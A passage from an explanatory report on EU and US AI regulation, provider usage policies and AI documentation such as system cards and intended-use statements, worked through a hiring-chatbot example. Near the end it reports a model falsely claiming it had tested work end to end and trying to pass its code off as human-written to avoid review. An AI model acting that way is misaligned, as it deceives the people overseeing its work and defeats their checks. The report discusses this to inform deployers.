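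A spam filter is subject to almost no duties under all four. A customer-service chatbot is normally subject only to transparency duties, mainly making clear to customers that they are talking to a machine.

The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and some predictions that a particular person will commit a crime. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to add the newest prohibition, which covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

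Under this ban, a provider may not sell a system intended for such images, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. The provider of an ordinary image generator must therefore guard against this use even if it never intended it. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to produce such images.

High-risk uses are legal but carry extra duties. The table gives examples from the settings in which these duties matter most.

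| Setting | High-risk | Normally not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Health | A safety part of a medical device that needs outside assessment, emergency triage | Booking appointments |
| Hiring | Targeting job adverts, filtering applications, evaluating candidates | Drafting a job advert |
| Credit and insurance | Scoring a person's creditworthiness, pricing life or health insurance | Detecting financial fraud |
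| Education | Deciding admissions, scoring exams | Drafting a worksheet for a teacher |
| Public benefits | Deciding who is eligible | Translating a leaflet |
| Policing | Judging the reliability of evidence | Removing names from files before publication |

The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* notes that the Commission's draft guidelines extend the hiring category to freelancers and platform workers. Services used by children have no equivalent category. A companion chatbot for teenagers must not exploit their age, but it is otherwise subject mostly to the transparency duties.

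### Exceptions for narrow tasks

A system on the high-risk list can escape the extra duties if it poses no significant risk and does not materially influence a decision. The European Commission's *Article 6* gives four ways to qualify, illustrated here with invented examples from a recruitment office:

- A narrow procedural task: the system copies qualifications from CVs into a spreadsheet.
- Improving finished human work: it corrects the grammar of a recruiter's assessment.
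- Detecting patterns in past decisions: it points out that one manager rejects unusually many older applicants, and a person looks into it.
- Preparing for an assessment: it translates applications before a recruiter reads them.

None of these exceptions applies if the system profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as likely performance at work. A tool that scores applicants almost always does that. A company also can't avoid the high-risk category by having a person make the final decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines make human oversight a duty for high-risk systems, and it has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) adds that a tool can be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision that a human makes.

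The provider first decides whether an exception applies, and it would save money by claiming one. No regulator has to agree beforehand, but the provider must write down its reasons before launch, show them to regulators on request, and register the system in an EU database. Registration at least lets regulators and journalists find these claims and examine them.

### Duties of the provider and the deployer

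The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, test its accuracy and security, and design it so that people can oversee it. It must also keep technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. For most uses on the list, including hiring, the provider carries out this check itself.

The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the deployer must also tell workers before introducing the system at work, and tell people when it is used in decisions about them.

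Some deployers must assess how an AI system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. According to the law firm Freshfields, this requirement covers public bodies and private firms that provide public services, for nearly all the listed uses except critical infrastructure. It also covers anyone who uses AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* lists education, healthcare, social services, housing and justice as examples of public services. The assessment identifies who the system will affect, how often the deployer will use it, what could go wrong and how the deployer would respond.

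This leaves a large gap in hiring. A public hospital that screens applicants with AI has to carry out the assessment, but an ordinary private company does not, even if it receives ten times as many applications. The Omnibus made the assessment less work by letting organizations reuse parts of a data protection assessment.

### Dates now in force

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for regulated products. The Omnibus postponed both.

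| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the main transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on sexual images without consent and on child abuse material, and the duty to mark AI-generated content for systems sold before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit |
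| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gave itself more time. That criticism is fair for the list of high-risk uses, which the Omnibus did not change, but less fair for the new prohibition and the changes to companies' obligations to each other.

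Systems already on the market get longer to comply. A company that first sells a screening tool in November 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. This rewards companies for launching early and leaving the product unchanged. A provider that redesigns its tool to make it fairer could become subject to the full duties, while a rival with an older and worse tool avoids them. Buyers can remove this advantage by writing the high-risk duties into their contracts now.

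EU data protection law already restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

### American rules tied to use

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act. Its oldest example of the same approach is in medicine, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device according to its intended use. The agency infers intent from labels, advertising and other evidence, so a disclaimer does not help much if the seller promises a diagnosis in its sales material.

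A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinicians. The software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

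The hospital's reply-drafting tool could therefore suggest a dose to a nurse and remain exempt if it showed the guideline and patient details behind the suggestion. The public chat app would not be exempt if it suggested the same dose to a parent, because a parent is not a health professional. The FDA revised its guidance in January 2026 to be more lenient toward software that gives clinicians a single recommendation when only one is medically appropriate.

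Under FDA rules, a company does not intend a new use for a device already lawfully on the market merely because it knows that clinicians use the device that way. The Commission's draft guidelines are stricter about general-purpose systems, as the hiring example below shows.

Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as rights, safety or access to public services. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the systems, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

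"Principal basis" is a narrower test than the EU's "materially influencing". Suppose an American benefits agency weighs five factors equally and an AI score is one of them. The score clearly influences the outcome, but the agency could argue that it is not the principal basis.

State laws put most of the duties on the organisation that makes the decision:

- Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, and forbids uses that have a discriminatory effect.
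- New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools and notice to candidates.
- California's privacy regulations give businesses until January 2027 to provide notice, an explanation on request and, in some cases, a way to opt out when automated technology makes significant decisions about jobs, credit, housing, education or healthcare.
- Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, with duties for developers too, but postponed it before it took effect.

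New York's experience shows that such duties can easily have little effect. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found bias audits from only 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The others did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment and lets each employer decide whether its tool does. California's regulations have a similar limit, but they define meaningful human involvement as requiring a reviewer who understands the output, considers it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

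California also has a law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, that covers part of what the EU leaves out. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take measures against sexually explicit images. The knowledge requirement is a weakness, because a 14-year-old who claims to be 19 gets none of the extra protection unless the operator has another way to tell.

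### What providers require by contract

AI companies set similar conditions in their usage policies, which apply in every country where they sell. The table compares three sets of terms from late 2024 and 2025. Companies revise these terms often, so customers should check the current text.

| | Anthropic, September 2025 | OpenAI, October 2025 | Google, December 2024 policy and Gemini API terms |
|---|---|---|---|
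| Human review | A qualified professional reviews advice and decisions in fields such as law, health, finance and employment | No high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review | No automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights without human supervision |
| Medical and legal advice | Covered by the same review | No tailored advice that needs a licence unless a licensed professional is suitably involved | API customers may not use it in clinical practice or to give medical advice |
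| Disclosure | Tell consumers that AI helped to produce the advice or decision | No rule specific to these fields | No passing off AI output as human work in order to deceive |
| Minors | Own chatbot for adults only, business customers may serve minors with extra safeguards | ChatGPT from age 13, with a parent's permission under 18 | API customers may not build services aimed at under-18s |

The wording of a review requirement can greatly change how much checking it demands. Under Anthropic's terms, a bank that gives customers investment advice must have a finance professional check the advice. Any employee might satisfy a requirement for "human review", and one manager watching a dashboard of 1,000 decisions a day might satisfy one for "human supervision". Anthropic's rule is the strictest of the three but covers only consumer services. Whether a tool for screening job applicants counts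 is arguable, since recruiters see the output and applicants do not.

Contracts can change faster than laws, and a provider can enforce them by closing an account, but it usually cannot see whether a human review took place. The people the conditions protect are also not parties to the contract. A job applicant rejected by an unsupervised chatbot cannot sue the employer for breaking OpenAI's terms, and probably does not know that the employer broke them.

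### A chatbot that screens job applicants

Suppose an AI company launches a general chatbot in January 2028, after the EU's high-risk duties for hiring have begun. A private company in Belgium buys it to draft emails. Its recruiters soon start pasting in CVs and asking the chatbot to score each one out of ten. In one hiring round, they receive 2,000 applications and read only the 200 with the highest scores.

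Screening applicants is a high-risk use, and no exception applies because the scoring is profiling. Who must carry out the provider's duties depends on how the AI company described its product.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude those uses. The exclusion has to be clear and consistent across the instructions, contracts, sales material and technical documents. For example, a line in the terms of service ruling out recruitment is not enough if the advertising shows a recruiter comparing candidates.

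| | Hiring not clearly excluded | Hiring excluded everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chatbot high-risk as sold? | Yes | No |
| Who is the provider of the screening system? | The AI company | The employer |
| Who manages risks, tests it and assesses conformity? | The AI company | The employer |
| Who provides for human oversight? | The AI company designs it, the employer staffs it | The employer does both |
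| Who tells workers and applicants? | The employer | The employer |
| Must the AI company help? | Yes, as provider | Not under the rule on changed purposes |

In the right-hand column, the employer has changed the system's intended purpose, which its recruiters could do without writing any code. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who turns a system into a high-risk one replaces the AI company as the provider of that particular system. Freshfields gives almost the same example, a third party that puts a chatbot to a high-risk use.

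The usage policies in the table above would probably not move an AI company into the right-hand column. A rule that allows hiring decisions with human review restricts that use but does not exclude it. DLA Piper (2026) observes that many providers promote general-purpose products for recruitment and other high-risk fields, and warns that the draft guidelines may set a high bar for avoiding the high-risk category.

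The high bar is justified because, without it, a company could sell subscriptions to personnel departments and leave all the legal duties to them. But a general chatbot could help decide loans, exam results and benefit claims, and its provider would have to meet the duties for every such use it had not excluded. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European think tank on regulation, notes that the purpose and risk category of general-purpose and agentic systems are harder to determine. Many providers may prefer to exclude every use on the list. That would transfer the duties to employers, who know much less about the model.

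It would also remove most of the help they could expect. When a customer changes a system's purpose, the original provider must normally supply technical documentation, explain known weaknesses and give access for testing. The Omnibus spelled out these duties and made breaches punishable by fines. But the duties do not apply if the provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An AI company that has excluded hiring well enough to stay out of the high-risk category will usually have specified this too, so the employer has the weakest claim to help when it most needs it.

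The Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. This requirement might fill the gap, because the exemption for excluded uses does not mention such agreements. The employer could argue that the AI company is now its supplier, but the AI company would reply that it cannot owe assistance with a use its contract forbids. The Act does not settle this, so an employer should not rely on the argument to start screening applicants.

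Without help, the employer can do only part of the provider's job. It can test the chatbot on old applications, change the names and see whether the scores differ. If it cannot check for bias any other way, the Omnibus also lets it process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions. But it cannot examine the training data, and the AI company may replace the model next month.

The duties can fail even earlier if nobody notices the change of use. The recruiters think they have found a shortcut, the legal department believes the company bought an email assistant, and the AI company sees only text that resembles CVs. Raman and colleagues would have providers disclose their customers, but that list would show this employer as an ordinary office client. A more useful condition would require the AI company to alert the customer's administrator when an account repeatedly scores CVs.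 The administrator could then stop the practice, buy a specialist tool whose maker accepts the provider's duties, or limit the chatbot to copying qualifications into a spreadsheet.

If the employer were in Chicago or New York, the AI company's intentions would matter much less, because the employer would have to notify applicants regardless. This rule is simpler for applicants, but it gives the employer no right to the information it would need to check whether the scores are fair.

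### Whether human review catches errors

All these rules rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes, but experiments suggest that people often don't. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy even among the most experienced radiologists, who chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right but only about 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

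People also seem to follow biased AI recommendations in hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The participants were not making real hires, and professional recruiters might be more careful, but they might also have less time to check the recommendations.

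*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports more encouraging results from real decisions at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had made a risk-scoring tool show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, although they did not know about the fault. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, while the participants in the hiring experiment had much less information. A reviewer who sees only the AI's score and summary has almost no basis for disagreeing with the AI.

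Genuine human review does not always improve accuracy. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person outperformed the AI on their own. An agency should not assume that having an official decide benefit claims makes the system more accurate, but it might still want one to do so, because a claimant can question an official and the official can take account of something the form left out.

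Legara and colleagues list human review in name only as one way a deployment can fail. A condition that requires only "human review" allows this, so it should also specify what the reviewer sees, how much time each case gets and who can overrule the system. Reviewers can record their own judgment before they see the AI's, which takes longer but shows how often the two differ. If an employer's recruiters agree with the chatbot in 499 out of 500 cases, the employer should find out whether the chatbot is excellent or the recruiters have stopped reading the applications.

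Reviewers also have to check the right cases. The Belgian recruiters read only the 200 applications with the highest scores, so they might notice a weak candidate who scored too high but will miss any strong candidate who scored too low. If they would have shortlisted 5% of the 1,800 people whose applications they did not read, the chatbot has wrongly excluded 90 applicants, and reading the other 200 more carefully would not reveal this. Reading all 1,800 at three minutes each would take 90 hours. Reading a random sample of 100 would take five hours and would turn up about five of the mistakes, enough to show that the scoring needs investigation.

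## Writing documentation for each setting and reader

In the hiring example, the employer cannot tell whether the chatbot scores people fairly, and a rejected applicant may not know that a chatbot scored her. Documentation can give each of them the missing facts, but no single document will suit both, because the applicant has no use for a 300-page report on tests and the employer's technical staff need more than a two-line notice. The writer of each document should start from the decision its reader has to make and include whatever could change it.

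| Reader | Decision | Needs to know | What the writer may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whether to allow the system or order changes | Test methods and results, training data, safeguards and how they failed | Very little, though the regulator must keep much of it confidential |
| Deployer | Whether to buy the system, and for what | Intended and excluded uses, error rates for its own languages and groups, known faults | Training methods, the inner workings of safety classifiers |
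| Operator | Whether to accept, correct or stop an output | Typical mistakes, what to check, how to switch the system off | Almost all technical detail |
| Affected person | Whether to contest a decision | That AI played a part, what part, the main reasons, how to object | Source code, other people's data, exact rules for catching fraud |
| Researcher | Whether the provider's claims hold up | Version tested, method, sample size, failures | Working attacks, personal data, test questions still in use |

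Security is a good reason to withhold some details. If a safety classifier misses 3% of attempted attacks, the provider can publish that rate, which customers need, and withhold the prompts that got through, which would mainly help attackers. Trade secrecy can also be a good reason. An account of how a company trained its model could save a rival months of work but would rarely change a hospital's decision. Trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold the model's error rate, though, because nobody can copy a model from that. Brevity is the usual reason to leave details out of documentation for operators, since a nurse who receives a 40-page manual will probably read none of it.

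Whatever the reason for an omission, the provider should state what kind of information is missing and who outside the company has seen it. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a test went badly or was never run. Some omissions protect people, since transparency can do harm when it reveals sensitive information, as Raman and colleagues note. For example, a hospital that published its error rate for a group of four patients might reveal who they were.

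### From datasheets to system cards

Most of today's documents are based on two research proposals. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet explains why and how the data were collected, what they contain and who maintains them. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which cover a model's intended use, performance and limits in a page or two. Their proposal also asked for results broken down by group and condition, because a face-analysis model that is right 95% of the time overall might be right much less often for older women.

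Both proposals work best when a model has one task. A general-purpose model has no obvious list of groups and conditions to test, and its behaviour depends partly on filters and instructions outside the model. Companies now use several longer or more specialised documents alongside the original two:

- System card: the tests, risks and safeguards of a new model or system at release, for customers, researchers and the press.
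- Risk report: the overall danger from all of a company's models, and whether its safeguards are sufficient.
- Technical file: detailed evidence that a system meets the law, for a regulator.
- Instructions for use: what a deployer must do to run the system safely.
- Public summary: a short account of one subject, such as the training data, for anyone with an interest in it.
- Notice: a few sentences telling an affected person that AI played a part, and what they can do about it.

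A system card and a risk report can depend on each other. Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, but not always a new risk report. If a model is "significantly more capable" than those Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company must publish an analysis of how the new model changes the risks, and can do so in the system card. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 refers to the August 2026 risk report to explain why Anthropic had become less certain after incidents in cybersecurity tests, so someone who reads only the card will miss part of the argument.

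A public summary can also be less useful than its title suggests. The EU requires providers of general-purpose models to summarise their training content. The *EU Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* says the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". It lists the main data collections and describes other sources in words, largely so that copyright holders can enforce their rights. A hospital will still have to test the model to find out whether it has learned the names of local medicines.

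### What the EU sends to whom

The EU divides information about a model by recipient. The European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice* has a transparency chapter for all providers of general-purpose models and a safety chapter only for the few that make the most advanced ones. The transparency chapter includes a *Model Documentation Form* with three boxes beside each item to show whether it is for the EU's AI Office, national authorities, or downstream firms that build the model into their own systems.

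Builders should receive their items without asking. The AI Office receives its items only on request, and national authorities have to go through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what the authorities strictly need.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range | A range |
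| Maximum input size | Yes | No | Yes |
| Computing used in training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Training steps and reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Types of data source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider looked for bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware, software and means of connection | No | No | Yes |

At the form's recommended lengths, the descriptions for builders total about 1,100 words, compared with about 2,700 for the AI Office. Builders learn how to connect the model but not how well it works. The form has no field for test results, known faults or performance in different languages. Builders also don't receive the account of bias checks, although a firm making a recruitment tool would badly need it.

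Builders can ask signatories for further information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limits or to meet their own legal duties, according to the transparency chapter reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Signatories must supply it within 14 days except in unusual circumstances, though they can still protect trade secrets. To use this right well, builders need to know what to ask. Useful questions include which languages the provider tested, which groups the model served worst, and what the model returns when a safeguard blocks a request.

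The item on intended uses is also weak because it lets a provider list either the uses it intends or the uses it prohibits, without requiring both. If a provider enters "data analysis, customer support and productivity", an employer cannot tell whether the provider expected anyone to use the model to score job applicants.

Even a correct entry can mislead. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight model from Gnani.AI that accepts 131,072 tokens of input. At one stage of training, the model scored 95.9 for finding exact information in about 8,000 tokens, but only 14.0 at the full length. Later training improved its average recall considerably. A builder who knew only the maximum input size would have had no reason to check how well the model found information at that length.

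More importantly, the same report warns that the last stage of training raised the share of answers in English from 8.7% to 91.7% in a test of extracting answers from texts in Indian languages. That stage improved mathematics, science and instruction following, but its rewards did not require answers in the language of the question. A call centre that serves Tamil speakers needs to know about this switch to English more than it needs the number of parameters, but no item on the EU form covers it. Raj and colleagues reported it anyway, along with an experimental fix that they did not release.

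Gnani.AI started from a model made by Nvidia. Under the code, a company that changes a model enough to become the provider of the modified version has to document only its changes. A builder may therefore need documents from both companies, and should check that both sets describe the versions it is using.

AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to update their documents when the facts change and keep old versions until ten years after the model goes on the market. An investigator in 2034 could then see what a provider told builders in 2027. But the chapter states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so even complete documents don't prove that a provider has obeyed the law.

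Providers of open models don't have to prepare the documents for the AI Office or for builders. To qualify, they must license the model so that anyone can use, change and share it, and publish its weights along with information on its architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary of training content. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most capable ones.

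The exemption makes sense for information that a builder can get by inspecting the files, such as the number of parameters, but less sense for facts about training, which a builder can't learn from the weights. A hospital that downloads an open model to protect its patients' privacy may therefore get less documentation than one that uses a hosted model. The first hospital should look for a provider that publishes more than the law requires, and budget for more tests of its own.

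### High-risk systems and the people they affect

High-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, need more documentation. Their providers must prepare a technical file before launch and keep it for ten years. The file covers the system's purpose, design, data, tests, risk management, human oversight and post-sale monitoring plan. Small firms can use a simplified form.

The regulator can demand the file, but the deployer normally receives only the instructions for use. These must set out the intended purpose, expected accuracy, foreseeable risks, the input the system needs, how to interpret its output and how people can oversee it. Where appropriate, they must also give performance for particular groups. The maker of a hiring tool must therefore tell its customers how accurate the tool is, even if the supplier of the underlying model gave it no accuracy figures. The maker will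 then have to measure accuracy itself, which is sensible because accuracy depends on the whole tool. For the uses on the EU's list, these duties start in December 2027.

People affected by a high-risk system get much less information. The deployer tells them that it uses the system in decisions about them, and they can usually ask it to explain the system's role and the main elements of any decision that seriously affects them.

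A notice can satisfy the law and still be useless. "We may use automated tools to support recruitment" gives an applicant nothing to contest. A better notice would read:

> A chatbot scored all 2,000 applications against the job description. A recruiter read the 200 with the highest scores, and yours was not among them. A person will read your application if you reply to this message by 14 March.

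The employer can withhold the exact scoring instructions, since applicants could tailor their CVs to them, but it should still disclose which qualifications counted. It should not simply ask the chatbot to explain the score, because the explanation may have little to do with how the chatbot produced the score.

California requires hospitals and clinics to label AI-written messages about a patient's health and explain how to reach a person, but it exempts messages that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed. The exemption is reasonable if the review is careful, but a rushed review gives the patient very little protection in place of the warning. A hospital could include the notice in every AI-written message at almost no cost.

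### Filling in the technical file

A company with a legal duty to write a technical file still has to decide who writes each part. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) offers free templates for data, models and applications, and the team responsible for each part fills in its own. The application's documents refer to those for its models and data, so nobody has to copy the same facts into three files. Each version stays unchanged once finished, so an investigator can reconstruct what the company knew at the time. The *Model Documentation Template* shows the relevant article of the AI Act beside the fields and has space for the owner, version and reviewers.

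Lucaj and colleagues tried the templates on an online clothing retailer's system for estimating customers' measurements from photographs. The data document records that most customers in a sample of images have light skin. The model document records that the part of the system that traces silhouettes works about equally well across genders and skin tones, but less well for some body shapes. Its average error is still smaller than that of a trained person taking measurements. But a small error can grow as it passes through the rest of the system, so the team that recommends clothing sizes knows to test the complete system on different body shapes.

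They also interviewed 15 people, mostly researchers and developers. The 13 without a legal background were largely unaware of what the Act requires companies to document. Many found the templates too long for someone with a single task, and developers said they would mainly record what their tools could log automatically. One interviewee thought developers could not easily predict inappropriate uses. That is true, but developers know what they tested and can warn against relying on the model for anything else. Later users of the model can also add to the templates' section on known uses.

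Several participants asked how to protect trade secrets. Lucaj and colleagues suggest naming the type of model and its architecture without describing how the company fine-tuned it. That works for a buyer's copy but is risky in the regulator's copy, because the Act requires that copy to describe training methods.

The interviews collected opinions on the templates and did not measure whether the finished documents improved anyone's decisions. No nurse, recruiter or affected person took part. The templates are a good way to organise a regulator's file, but a company would still need something much shorter for the people who operate the system.

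### Two American disclosure rules

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Every report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any generally applicable restrictions.

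Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took under their published safety framework. They can put all this in a system card. They may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Other governments should also require developers to describe and justify what they remove, since this shows readers where the gaps are.

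The Californian report is public, while most of the EU form stays private. But a deployer learns little from the Californian report about ordinary errors. A developer could meet the requirement on intended uses with one vague sentence, and does not have to report accuracy, or results by language or group. The report covers only generally applicable restrictions, so it can also omit the special terms for vetted users.

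A federal rule on health-record software is much closer to what a deployer needs. From January 2025, makers of certified software had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied with it. These cover the tool's purpose, the patients and users it suits, uses to avoid, training data, fairness, outside testing, performance and maintenance. If nobody has tested the tool on data from elsewhere, the software must show that the information is missing. The software must also have a place to record the same facts about tools that a hospital buys from another company.

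The rule requires disclosure but sets no minimum level of performance. The input variables it specifies are mostly personal characteristics, such as race, sex and age, so a developer could have covered all of them without mentioning that Epic's original sepsis model relied on antibiotic orders. The 31 facts are for clinicians and hospital staff, so a patient who wants to contest a decision may never see them.

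In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider cut to its rules for health-record software. A hospital should check whether the change has taken effect before relying on the rule. Either way, it can put the list in its purchase contracts, and add input variables and results from similar hospitals.

### One system card for two releases

When a provider offers one model under different release conditions, readers need to know which version was used in each test. Anthropic's June 2026 system card covers both the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic chose which version to test based on the question, and labelled the results accordingly.

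| Evidence | Version tested | Use to a Fable customer |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Mythos 5 | Shows what someone could gain by getting past the safeguards |
| Attempts to get around the cybersecurity safeguards | Fable 5 | Describes the product the customer can buy |
| Experts' attempts to plan biological or chemical attacks | Mostly an earlier snapshot of the model, without its trained refusals | Gives a rough upper limit on the danger |
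| Behaviour towards users and operators | Mainly Mythos 5, with some tests of Fable 5 | A fair guide where the safeguards do not intervene |

The biological tests therefore used a third version, which neither group of customers can use. Anthropic did not directly compare this version's performance with the finished model's, but expected the relevant capabilities to be similar. Testing without refusals is a sensible way to measure danger, because an attacker might get around them, but it is poorly suited to finding out how well a customer's tool will work.

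Labels can also be wrong. Two days after publication, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. Two weeks later it corrected "low" to "very low" in the summary's description of the risk from the model's own misbehaviour, to match the main text. A list of changes at the front makes these corrections easy to find, but a customer who saved the first copy would not have them.

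Fable customers may also need the documents for another model. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers the requests that a safeguard catches, so users see the behaviour of both models. The API by default blocks those requests and returns a reason, and the developer has to arrange for another model to answer. In June, a hospital's drafting tool built on the API might therefore have given no reply to a question about poisoning, while Opus answered the same question in Anthropic's app.

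The most useful warning for the maker of a public chat app takes up only a few lines. Anthropic found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. It largely addressed this by changing the standing instructions in its own chat app, and was still working on a fix in training. A company that builds a separate app writes its own instructions, so it cannot assume that its app includes Anthropic's changes.

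The bank's engineers should read a different part, where Anthropic describes the model's shortcomings. In one case, Claude said it had tested work from end to end when it had not. In another, it tried to claim that a human had written its code to avoid a second review. A bank that lets the agent report its own test results or label its own changes needs to know this before setting the agent's permissions.

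These warnings are easy to miss. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that the card runs to 319 pages. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic still did not disclose the number of parameters, the architecture or much about training. The AI Office could ask for most of these details, but few deployers would need them. A two-page guide for each common setting, with links to the relevant tests, would help deployers much more.

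A deployer of Fable still has to test several things for itself:

- How often the safeguards interrupt its ordinary work, for example by sending 1,000 typical requests and counting the blocks.
- What its software does after a block, and whether the user can tell that another model has answered.
- How the model behaves under the deployer's own instructions, especially with people in distress.
- How well the system works in its customers' languages, since Anthropic warns that quality varies between them.
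- Whether its staff catch the errors that remain.

It cannot leave these checks to Anthropic, which acknowledges that it can monitor its customers' deployments far less well than its own. An organisation that uses Mythos without the cybersecurity safeguards instead needs to test who can access the model, what its agents can do, and whether it could tell from its logs that an employee had attacked someone else's system.

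Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* uses a simpler rule, reporting the public model's scores with safeguards on unless a note states otherwise. Providers should make this the default for all public claims and report tests without safeguards separately for readers who want to judge the danger.

### Writing an intended-use statement

Nearly every document described here includes a statement of intended use, and it is the part that most readers will look at first. A weak statement for the hospital's drafting tool might read:

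> This assistant uses AI to help healthcare professionals communicate with patients. It can make mistakes, so users should check its output.

Almost any medical chatbot could carry this text. A nurse can't tell from it whether she may use the tool for a child, or what to check the draft against. With invented test results, a better version would be:

> This tool drafts replies to written messages from adult patients about appointments, repeat prescriptions, and test results that a clinician has already explained to them. Only nurses and doctors who have completed the hospital's training may use it. The tool cannot send messages, and a clinician must compare each draft with the patient's record before sending it. Staff must not use the tool for children, new symptoms, changes of dose, emergencies, or deciding whom to treat first, and must pass these messages to the duty nurse. In tests on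 500 past messages in each language, 2% of English drafts and 6% of Polish drafts contained an error that could have affected care. Nobody has tested the tool in other languages. Staff can have the tool switched off at any hour by calling extension 4400.

A children's hospital can see at once that the tool is unsuitable. A manager can see that Polish drafts need more careful review, and a nurse knows where to send a message about chest pain. The supplier can write the first two paragraphs, but the hospital has to provide the local test results and the telephone number.

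As with the hiring chatbot, the exclusions have to match the supplier's other documents. An advertisement showing the tool sorting emergency patients would undermine the statement. The software should also enforce the exclusions where possible, for instance by blocking drafts for patients under 18. If the logs show that nurses often try to use the tool for children, the supplier should test it for that use or find out what the nurses lack.

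### Documents for three settings

The public chat app, the hospital and the bank could all use the same model and start from the same system card, but each needs different documents beyond that. The chat app has by far the most users and no professional to check its answers, so it depends on a short message that people will read. The hospital relies on its clinicians to check answers, while the bank relies on limits to what its agent can do. Each row of the table gives the fact the writer should put first.

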